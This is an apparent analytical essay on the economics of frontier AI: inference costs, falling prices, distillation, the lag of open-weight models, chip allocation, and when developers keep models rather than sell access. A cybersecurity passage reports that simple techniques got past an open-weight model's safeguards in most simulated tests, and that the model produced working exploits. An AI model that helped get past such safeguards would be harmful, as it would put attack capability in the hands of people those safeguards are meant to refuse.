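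The mixture would also change as costs fell. If expert-level work became 100 times cheaper, the developer could run a million experts. Applying the old high-effort setting to the improved model might also produce a small number of systems better than any human expert. So by the time expert labour is abundant, something stronger may already exist in small quantities. This weakens the more comforting reading of Ord's argument, in which a high price gives society time to adjust. The price delays mass use of each level of skill, but the developer can use the scarce version from the start, including to make the next version cheaper.

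### Falling costs and longer tasks

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a direct reply to Ord, accepts that hard new tasks often need a lot of inference and that this cost can't be spread across customers, but it disputes how long the burden lasts. One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell less, by about threefold in eight months.

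This decline comes from cheaper chips for the same amount of computation, software that gets more tokens out of each chip, and models trained to reason more concisely. Developers can also train a small model on the successful reasoning of a large one, a form of distillation. If costs continued to fall at the faster end of Epoch AI's estimated range, a job that first cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that the trend may slow, since a model can probably become too small for general agent work, and that distilled models seem more brittle and may look better on benchmarks than in real use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a similar fall in the price of a given benchmark score, but also that much recent progress at the top had required costlier models. Matching last year's best result can therefore get cheaper even as achieving this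 year's best gets more expensive.

Epoch AI also questions Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the effect of 100 times more inference. Ord read the figure mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. The charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axes, and later training methods may be considerably more efficient. If they are, training can improve a model more than Ord estimates, so each copy would need less inference and developers could run more copies.

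Developers can use the output of expensive inference as training data. Ord describes how Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The program searched through many possible moves, which made it play better but used much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the final program reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is about the level of the best human players. Training had therefore made the version that was cheap to run very strong, though still far weaker than the expensive one.

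In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the writer Gwern argued that language models would follow the same pattern. He wrote that extra search raises a score quickly and then stops helping, so a developer gets more from it by using the results to train a better model. Ord takes the possibility seriously but cautioned in 2025 that developers had not yet shown the full cycle of search and training working for language models, and that it might stall early. A developer can learn which reasoning was good much more easily from a solved mathematics problem than from an essay or a business plan.

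Another reply is that the rising bills can reflect longer tasks rather than more expensive labour. A model that completes an eight-hour job will generally use more tokens than one that completes a ten-minute job, just as a person would charge for more hours. The useful measure is the model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task, a comparison that Epoch AI credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

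METR's timed software tasks allow a rough comparison of model and human costs, because the records include both the tokens a model used and the value of a skilled person's time. The most informative tasks are those near the limit of each model's ability, which it completes about half the time. On these, the successful runs of leading models cost around 3 percent of the human price, and the fraction did not rise as the tasks grew from minutes to hours. Progress looks much the same when a success counts only if it costs less than one thirty-second of the human price, with the length of task that models can manage still doubling about every three months.

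These figures somewhat understate the models' cost. The token prices are approximate, and the long tasks on which a model succeeds may be unusually cheap ones. At a 50 percent success rate, an employer also pays for about one failure per success and for someone to tell them apart. If failures cost as much as successes, they would raise the 3 percent figure to 6 percent, before the cost of checking. Even after such corrections, AI would still cost less than people for software work of this kind, so the period Ord describes, in which it costs more, had not begun. His argument is stronger for performance that a model reaches only at extreme settings, like o3's, which METR's typical runs don't cover.

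### Evidence from 2026

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test on difficult work. It contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and a physicist from a neighbouring field considerably longer. The researchers gave each problem to AI agents with no hints, let them search the web and write programs, and compared their final answers with the specialists' answers. The costs in the table are based on token prices for each agent's work, but the researchers ran GLM 5.3 on a coding plan, which cost them $180 for this test and a second version without web search.

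| Agent's model | Solved, of 50 | Total cost | Output tokens | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116 | 0.9 million | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240 | 7.2 million | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95 | 5.8 million | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37 | 23.0 million | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $312 | 9.7 million | $14.84 |

Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem attempted. A physicist's eight-hour day, even at $50 an hour, would cost about 170 times as much. In this case, expert-level performance on a well-defined calculation was cheap enough to buy in bulk, though o3's most expensive setting had suggested the opposite less than two years earlier. Astra used only about 750,000 tokens per problem, including all the text it reread, compared with the 2.4 million per workday assumed in the previous section.

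DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as many tokens as Astra and solved little more than half the problems. The two models differ in many ways besides training, so the comparison can't measure the exchange rate c, but it does show that writing more did not make up for the difference between them. Astra solved every problem that any other agent solved. Sending the whole set to DeepSeek first and only its failures to Astra would cost about $91 at average prices instead of $116, but this saving depends on knowing which of DeepSeek's answers are wrong. The saving would shrink if DeepSeek failed on the problems where Astra spends the most.

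Chandra and colleagues chose problems with definite answers, and most of the problems extend known methods to a new case. Each agent had one attempt, and some contributors had used AI to help prepare their solutions. The researchers expect more advanced problems to need more resources, and they still see people as necessary for choosing what to calculate, which is also part of a physicist's job. Their results therefore show that a particular kind of expert labour has become cheap.

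The same model was expensive on a less familiar kind of problem. ARC-AGI-3, a later test from the ARC Prize Foundation, has an AI system play small games without being told the rules. People can solve every game. R&D World reported that the leading models at the test's launch all scored below 1 percent. Astra made what ARC Prize called a step-function change. Its standard run cost $26,098, and a run with software that managed its memory better cost $18,817.

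In the run with the memory software, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels it completed, so it did not succeed by trying everything. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model plays about as efficiently as a person once it grasps how a game works. Models that never grasp the rules gain little from more moves, and thousands of copies of the earlier models probably would not have done much better. Astra's cost supports Ord's expectation that a new ability is expensive when it first appears, while the physics results support Epoch AI's expectation that expert-level work need not stay expensive.

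### When a few systems are worth more

A developer needs to know what one more success costs and what it is worth. Three of the available comparisons give very different costs. The middle figure comes from Chollet and colleagues. They tested a program by the company Poetiq that makes Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles.

| Change | Total cost | Problems solved | Cost of each additional success |
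|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with 1,024 samples instead of 6 (100 puzzles) | $2,680 to $456,000 | 76 to 88 | about $38,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with repeated revision (100 puzzles) | $81 to $3,100 | 31 to 54 | about $130 |
| GPT-6 Astra instead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (50 physics problems) | $37 to $116 | 27 to 49 | about $3.60 |

The tests differ too much for these rows to show a trend, but in each row the last column gives the price of moving from cheap work to better work. In the first two rows the buyer pays for more inference from the same model, and in the third the buyer pays for a different model, whose owner has already paid for the training.

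Many cheap copies are the better use of chips when a job consists of separate tasks that the copies can already do and when mistakes are easy to catch. A company with 100,000 routine bug reports would gain little by giving them all to a better system that costs 100 times as much. If the cheap copies fix 80 percent and automatic tests identify the rest, the company can send only those 20,000 to the better system.

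A few expensive systems are worth more than many cheap copies when a problem is too hard for the copies, or when its steps depend on one another so closely that the work can't be divided. A chain of 20 steps succeeds only 36 percent of the time if each step has a 95 percent chance of being done correctly, but 82 percent of the time if that chance is 99 percent. A small gain in reliability can therefore matter more than a large increase in the number of copies, especially if nobody can check the intermediate steps.

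How much it makes sense to spend on an answer also depends on the answer's value. The answer to a customer's routine question is useful once, to that customer, but a proof, a drug design or a better way to train models can be reused at no further cost. Paying $38,000 to solve one more puzzle makes no sense, but the same sum would be a trivial expense for a developer that spends billions on computing if it bought a method that cut the cost of every future copy by 1 percent. A developer's own AI research includes many problems of this kind, so it has a reason to run its model at settings that few customers would pay for.

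In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell versions tuned to run cheaply, because inference accounts for most of the cost of a widely used model, and to keep the option of running much more capable versions for themselves or a few customers. The developer could then get more ability than the public from the same weights. How long that gap lasts depends on how soon the more capable version's results become cheap to produce, and on who else can produce them.

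## How long a lead lasts before others can run the same capability

A developer's lead lasts until someone else can run a model that does the same work. Three things shorten it. Running costs fall, so a task that only a rich buyer could afford one year becomes cheap the next. Rivals build comparable models through their own research. Rivals who can send questions to the developer's model can also train their own model on its answers, a method called distillation.

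A developer can make its model cheaper to run and still keep it private, so falling costs alone don't end a lead. They matter more once a second company sells or publishes an equally good model, because they determine how many people can afford to use it.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Price per token is a poor measure of what a result costs, because a newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. Researchers therefore fix a score on a benchmark, or standard test, and compare the lowest cost of reaching it at different dates.

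Gundlach and colleagues did this with tests of science, mathematics and programming. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. They then left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted this equation to the rest:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

Here β₂ measures how the price changes over time among models with equal scores. If time is in years and the logarithm is natural, a β₂ of −1.6 means the price falls fivefold each year, and −2.3 means tenfold. The main estimates lay roughly between those two values.

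Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

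If costs fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $100 today would cost $7.69 after one year and 59 cents after two. A budget of $1 million would pay for 10,000 such tasks now, 130,000 in a year and 1.7 million in two years. At the slower range of rates from Gundlach and colleagues, the $100 task would cost $10 to $20 after one year and $1 to $4 after two.

A single new product can account for much of a year's decline in cost. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task, which would reduce the cost of the $100 task to about $15.

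### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmark accounts for some of the disagreement. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The level of difficulty matters at least as much. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest band.

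Estimates also depend on how recently the capability was first reached. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of a newly reached level of performance initially falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. If the $100 task had just become possible and the decline slowed steadily between those two rates, the task would cost about $3 after one year and 30 to 40 cents after two.

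An earlier analysis by Cottier and colleagues tracked the price of tokens and found that it fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their own lower figures partly to counting all the tokens in a test, and partly to starting in 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. Their figures would have been lower still if they had not limited them to models that were the best value of their time. When they included other models, the measured decline shrank by almost half.

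A price also includes profit, and competition can reduce profit without any improvement in technology. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which leave little room for a markup because any hosting company can offer them. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attributed the remaining drop, about threefold a year, to better software and training methods. At that rate alone, the $100 task would still cost $33 after a year and $11 after two.

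Roodman and Bye suggest that prices may fall fastest at first because a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors arrive. If so, part of the steep early decline happens because the lead ends. That part is weak evidence of how fast costs fall during the lead for a developer that keeps its model to itself.

Prices may also not reflect the cost of running the models. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so subsidies may explain some of the fall in prices. Another commenter expected the full price of finished work to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries, checks and a person's approval. Both objections seem right to me in direction, but neither commenter estimated the size of the effect.

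### Independent development

Rivals can catch up without seeing a model's answers, because the methods that produced it spread and improve. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a rival with a sixth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in a year, and a rival with a thirty-sixth could match it in two.

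GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2. The two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, less than a tenth as many. These figures don't show how much of the reduction in computation came from Moonshot's own research and how much from copying.

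*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by a self-described non-expert, argues that such efficiency gains come less from better learning algorithms than people assume. It estimates that better algorithms have improved efficiency roughly tenfold in total since 2018, excluding the switch to the Transformer, the network design that today's language models use. It attributes much of the remaining gain to better training data.

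Nanochat, one of the essay's examples, is a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat $73, a roughly 600-fold drop over seven years. The essay suggests that the drop could be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the machines, and 8-fold from better data. This split is a guess, but it matters for how long a lead lasts, because a developer can keep expert-written training data private, while rivals can read about a new algorithm in a paper.

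Two Chinese releases show different routes to catching up. According to the newsletter Interconnects, DeepSeek got close to the frontier with its R1 model by turning to reasoning models faster than many American companies. Moonshot built Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, by scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments. Interconnects estimated that K3 had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a much-debated six to nine.

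### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, usually called the teacher, a developer sends it a large set of prompts, such as programming problems or research questions, and saves the replies. The developer discards the bad replies, for instance by running the teacher's code against automatic tests, then trains its own model, the student, to give a higher probability to each token of the remaining replies. It can then test the student to find where it is weak and send the teacher more prompts of that kind.

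Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another model, the teacher. It doesn't require the teacher's weights, so selling access to the teacher is enough to make distillation possible, and a developer that withholds the teacher also withholds the training material. Having the weights makes distillation easier, because someone who has them can see the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, not just the one it chose, and can't have their access cut off.

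*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that the threefold annual gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured comes mainly from developers distilling their own models, because small models trained on the output of the largest ones improve as the largest ones do. If so, falling prices and distillation by rivals are closely related, since a competitor can build a cheap version of a company's best model with the same technique the company uses to make one to sell.

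Anthropic has reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, that it attributes to distillation by rivals. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could reach. If, for illustration, each reply were 2,000 tokens long and cost $20 per million tokens, the replies would total about 32 billion tokens and cost $640,000. Even ten times that amount would be less than 1% of the nearly $1 billion that Delaney and Acharya give for a frontier training run. A rival still has to pay to train its own model, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much that model gained from them.

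On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

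The public evidence fits the second view somewhat better. Distillation can't explain how a company trains and runs a model with trillions of weights, and Interconnects' account of K3 credits Moonshot with work in many areas. But an outsider can't tell from benchmark scores how much of a student model's skill came from distillation and how much from its developer's own work. Cutting off access would lengthen the leaders' advantage considerably if distillation is the main reason rivals catch up. If it is one of several reasons, rivals would still catch up, but later.

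### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models give the clearest measure of a lead, because their release dates are public and anyone can test them. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

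The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so it is shortest at release:

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. His figures therefore leave out any time a developer spent using a model internally before its release.

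Other broad measures give similar results. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on the ECI, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's timed tasks and found that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla calculated that the length of task closed models can complete had been doubling every 5.5 months, so this lead meant they could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. If that length doubled every three months instead, the same lead would mean tasks nearly three times as long, so the difference in what the models can do can grow even if the lag in months stays constant.

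The lag looks longer on tests whose questions are not public. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by letting its questions into the training data. If open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, the three-month figure is too low.

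Old tests can hide the gap because every recent model gets nearly full marks on them. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history into eras and compares models on the benchmarks that mattered in each. Two current indexes from the same company can also disagree. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that when Kimi launched, Artificial Analysis's other main index placed it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

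A rival that catches up in ability doesn't necessarily take the leader's customers. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because closed models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. Moonshot's prices lend this some support. It charged half as much as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, according to Willison, but the same as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol.

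### Cybersecurity

The lag matters most where a capability is dangerous, because defenders can use the time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in summer 2026, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well on them as closed models released four months earlier. It fell further behind on a simulated attack on a company network, getting only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

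AISI also warned that the result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's tests also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

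The five-month figure is the time until an open-weight model could do the same kind of thing, and Barry's is the time until one reached the same score. By either measure, restricting Mythos gave defenders a head start of months. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used it in that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Zhipu's release then made a comparable ability available to people Anthropic would have refused. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the simulated tests.

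### Weights without chips

Anyone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy would take 18 chips, not counting the memory needed for users' requests.

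Smaller models need less hardware, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A person with such a card can therefore run a model at home that performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier, but only as much as one machine can handle.

An operator only a few months behind in model ability can be years behind in the number of copies it can run. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. If both ran the same downloaded model equally efficiently, Colossus 2 could run about 14 copies for every one at Horinger. If Horinger added no chips and software gains tripled the number of copies it could run each year, it would need nearly two and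 a half years to match the number Colossus 2 could run today at the same level of ability. The comparison covers only two sites, and memory and communication between chips could change the ratio for inference.

A company without enough chips can rent them or pay a hosting firm to run the model. But while demand for chips exceeds supply, it has to outbid other buyers. Companies with large data centres can also download a new open-weight model, so its release adds to what they can do.

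How much this protects a lead depends on how many copies a job needs. Replacing the work of a large engineering staff takes many chips running all day, while breaking into a computer may take very few. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

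## When it pays a developer to keep a model and when to sell access

A developer has to use its lead before others catch up. It can sell access to the model, run copies of it for its own research, or build products and businesses that rivals can't yet match. While chips are scarce, it has to divide them among these uses.

### Dividing scarce chips

In an invented example, a developer has 100,000 chips, with 60,000 serving customers and 40,000 doing its own work. Moving one chip from customers to research would lose $3 an hour in fees and add research worth $5 an hour, so the developer should move it. The advantage shrinks as more chips move. Each further chip loses more in fees, because the developer turns away its least profitable customers first, and adds less research value, because its researchers have already run their best experiments. In general, a developer should shift chips until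 the last one is worth the same in either use, which in this example might be $4 an hour.

The rule applies to the last chip, but published accounts show only averages. According to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. Customers paid Anthropic nearly $12 billion in the second quarter alone, as implied by the revenue and growth figures in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. So each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in, on average, about $4 or more.

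That isn't necessarily a reason to serve more customers, because the next dollar of compute might have brought in much less. Subscribers on a flat fee, for example, pay nothing extra that month if Anthropic raises their limits. The accounts don't show whether Anthropic had the balance right.

The cost of using a chip internally also changes through the day as customer demand rises and falls. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

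A developer that turns customers away at busy times can lose their future purchases to competitors, as well as the immediate sale. When Anthropic capped usage during peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios. A developer has to count these lost sales as part of the cost of using chips for research instead of for customers.

Microsoft takes this longer view when it puts its own products and research ahead of Azure customers in allocating chips. Stratechery attributes this order to the higher margins and higher lifetime value of Microsoft's own products, where lifetime value means the profit from a customer over the whole relationship. In Microsoft's transcript of the January 2026 call, chief executive Satya Nadella is less specific, saying that each product has its own margin and lifetime value and that Microsoft wants the best mix across its businesses while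 supply is short. A chip may therefore go to a use that earns less this quarter.

Contracts limit how far a company can follow the rule. On the same call, Amy Hood said customers had already signed up for many of the new GPUs for most of the chips' useful life. Microsoft can't move those GPUs to research when research becomes more valuable.

How much a company gives up by using its chips one way also depends on its other businesses. Stratechery describes serving ChatGPT's huge consumer base as a large opportunity cost for OpenAI, at least until advertising brings in more money, because business customers would pay more to use the same chips. Meta has no cloud or enterprise business that needs the same chips, so it gives up much less by serving consumers.

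### What an exclusive edge is worth

Even a developer with spare chips may earn more by keeping a model to itself, because some uses of a model are worth less when other companies have access to it too. Trading is the clearest case. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a share priced at $100 will soon be worth $110. A firm that is the only one with this prediction can buy gradually at close to $100. But if ten firms have it, they all buy at once and push the price towards $110 before any of them has bought much.

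In their 1986 paper *A Monopolistic Market for Information*, the economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer consider someone who sells information to traders. Prices reveal part of what informed traders know, so information loses value as it spreads, and the seller can sometimes earn more by adding errors to it. Their 1988 paper *Selling and Trading on Information in Financial Markets* lets the seller trade on the information too. An owner who doesn't mind risk has reason to keep the information and trade on it, while one who dislikes risk may do better to sell, because the buyers then carry some of the risk.

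Both results have counterparts in AI. A developer that sells a weaker version of its model and keeps the stronger one is doing something like adding errors to the information. A developer that isn't sure its model can beat the market may prefer steady fees from a trading firm to the risk of trading with its own money.

Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model of informed trading gives an idea of how quickly the value falls. If n risk-neutral traders have the same information, their combined profit is 2√n/(n + 1) times what one of them would earn alone.

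| Traders with the same information | Combined profit, compared with a single trader | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 47% |
| 10 | 57% | 6% |
| 100 | 20% | 0.2% |

If a developer could charge one trading firm everything the firm earned from the information, sharing it with that firm would reduce the profit by only 6 percent. The firm's experience and capital could easily make up for that loss. Sharing with a hundred firms would destroy most of the value, whatever the developer charged. So selling access to everyone can be a bad idea even when an exclusive partnership is almost as good as keeping the model.

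Most work is less sensitive than trading to others using the same model. Two hospitals can use the same model to write up patients' notes without making each other's notes worse. When companies use AI to cut costs, competition passes some of the savings on to customers as lower prices, but the work still gets done. The argument for exclusivity is strongest where a company profits by acting before others, as in trading, or by owning the result, as with a patent on a drug.

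Stratechery argues that holding a model back also protects the prices of the models a developer does sell. Open-weight rivals have less to distil, so they improve more slowly and customers have fewer cheap substitutes. Stratechery adds that this could keep chip prices down for the leading developers, because other companies have less reason to rent chips to run free models if those models are worse.

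### Building a business in-house

Marcus Abramovitch applies the argument about trading to whole companies in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* (2026). He reasons that developers can't cut their spending without falling behind, that they can't raise prices much because open-weight competitors catch up within 6 to 12 months, and that investors will eventually stop covering the losses. He therefore expects developers to keep some models and make money with them directly, through partnerships or their own new companies in fields such as trading and drug development.

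His central claim is that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. Two firms would then share half the original value, a quarter each. In Kyle's model, the total also falls, but a second firm reduces it by 6 percent instead of 50, so the claim seems too strong even for trading.

Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, reach a similar conclusion about trading, though they don't use the inverse rule. They treat internal use as one of four markets for AI, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. They write that a developer whose model could pick stocks might reasonably make the trades itself instead of selling the model. Their other examples of internal use include advertising and drug design. They note that DeepSeek began as a side project of a firm that used AI for trading.

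A developer could trade and still sell access to AI, keeping for itself only the model or setting that gave it an edge. But trading is too small to replace the business of selling AI. Abramovitch puts the trading industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year and the largest firms' at up to $50 billion. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. To match that, it would have to win about a third of all trading revenue. Trading might have higher profit margins, so a smaller share could be enough, but that would still be a very large sum for a new entrant.

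Abramovitch's premise that developers need a new way to become profitable has also weakened. Sacra, which analyses private companies, reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the period by ordinary accounting, so it wasn't clearly profitable, but selling access was no longer using up its cash. Abramovitch's evidence that developers are already moving towards keeping models for themselves is weak. It includes longer internal use before release, a rumour that one start-up is trading, and Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, a company that might help it with drug discovery.

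In Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, Alex Kantrowitz proposes a less drastic change. A developer would stop selling its best model through an API, which lets other companies build on it, and sell only finished products that use it. Customers would still benefit from the model but couldn't use it to make competing products.

Kantrowitz says the choice depends on how close the competition is. One or two developers with a long lead should sell their models at a high markup. If several developers have models that are about equally good, the models sell cheaply and the profits go to whoever makes the best products. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are in between, with a narrow lead, and that their best move may be to build products that competitors can't yet build with older models. He thinks companies will compete over products anyway, and that established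 software companies are vulnerable because of their old products and slow organisations.

Stratechery likewise expects both companies to add features that compete with software providers, which it says fits with keeping their leading models private. Anthropic already sells Claude Code, a programming tool, so it could put a new model into a finished product at once. Building a drug company would take it much longer.

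### How much exclusive use must earn

The length of a lead matters because a developer earns nothing from a new business while it is setting it up. Suppose the lead lasts L months, the business takes k months to start, and selling access would earn s a month throughout the lead. Selling earns sL in total. Exclusive use earns e a month, but only for the remaining L − k months, so it pays better if

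e(L − k) > sL, or e > sL/(L − k).

The table assumes that the business takes two months to start and that selling access earns $100 million a month. All of these numbers are invented.

| Length of lead | Total from selling access | What exclusive use must earn in each working month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $300 million | $300 million |
| 4 months | $400 million | $200 million |
| 6 months | $600 million | $150 million |
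| 12 months | $1.2 billion | $120 million |

Suppose a developer keeps its model to run a business that takes two months to start. With a three-month lead, the business has only one month to earn as much as three months of selling access would. With a twelve-month lead, it has ten months, so it needs to earn only 20 percent more per month than selling access would. If the business takes as long to start as the lead lasts, keeping the model can't pay, however profitable the business is, unless it keeps earning after the lead ends.

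That condition matters a lot because a product can keep its customers after competitors catch up. In the three-month case, suppose the new business earns an extra $20 million a month for ten months after the lead ends. This adds $200 million, so the business needs to earn only $100 million in its one exclusive month. A trading strategy is less likely to keep earning extra money after the lead ends, since its profits fall as soon as others can copy it.

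The formula also treats sales revenue as independent of the lead, which Kantrowitz's argument contradicts. If a twelve-month lead lets the developer sell access for $100 million a month, exclusive use must earn $120 million. If a three-month lead lowers the price so much that sales bring in only $20 million, exclusive use must earn only $60 million. A narrow lead leaves less time to use the model, but the developer also gives up less revenue by not selling access. It may also reduce the product's earnings, since competitors can soon build the same thing.

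Selling access can also shorten the lead if rivals distil the model. Suppose the lead would last six months if the developer kept the model but four if it sold access. Selling then earns $400 million in total. The business has four working months, so it needs to earn only $100 million a month to match that, instead of $150 million.

The developer could also sell access while it prepares the business and stop when the business is ready. It would then give up sales only while the business was running, so any business that earned more than $100 million a month would be worthwhile. But the developer would risk distillation in the meantime, and customers might not build anything on a model they expected to lose access to.

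The calculation leaves out start-up costs, risk and the chips each option needs. It also leaves out revenue from older models, which a developer can go on selling while it keeps the new one for itself, so the $100 million should include only what the new model would add. If most customers are happy with the old model, the developer gives up little revenue by keeping the new one.

### The case for selling

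Selling access brings in cash immediately, and developers have enormous bills to pay. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion, more than half of its revenue, according to Sacra. The company has also promised to buy about $800 billion of computing, Mowshowitz reports. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) contrasts these obligations with customers' freedom to leave at any time.

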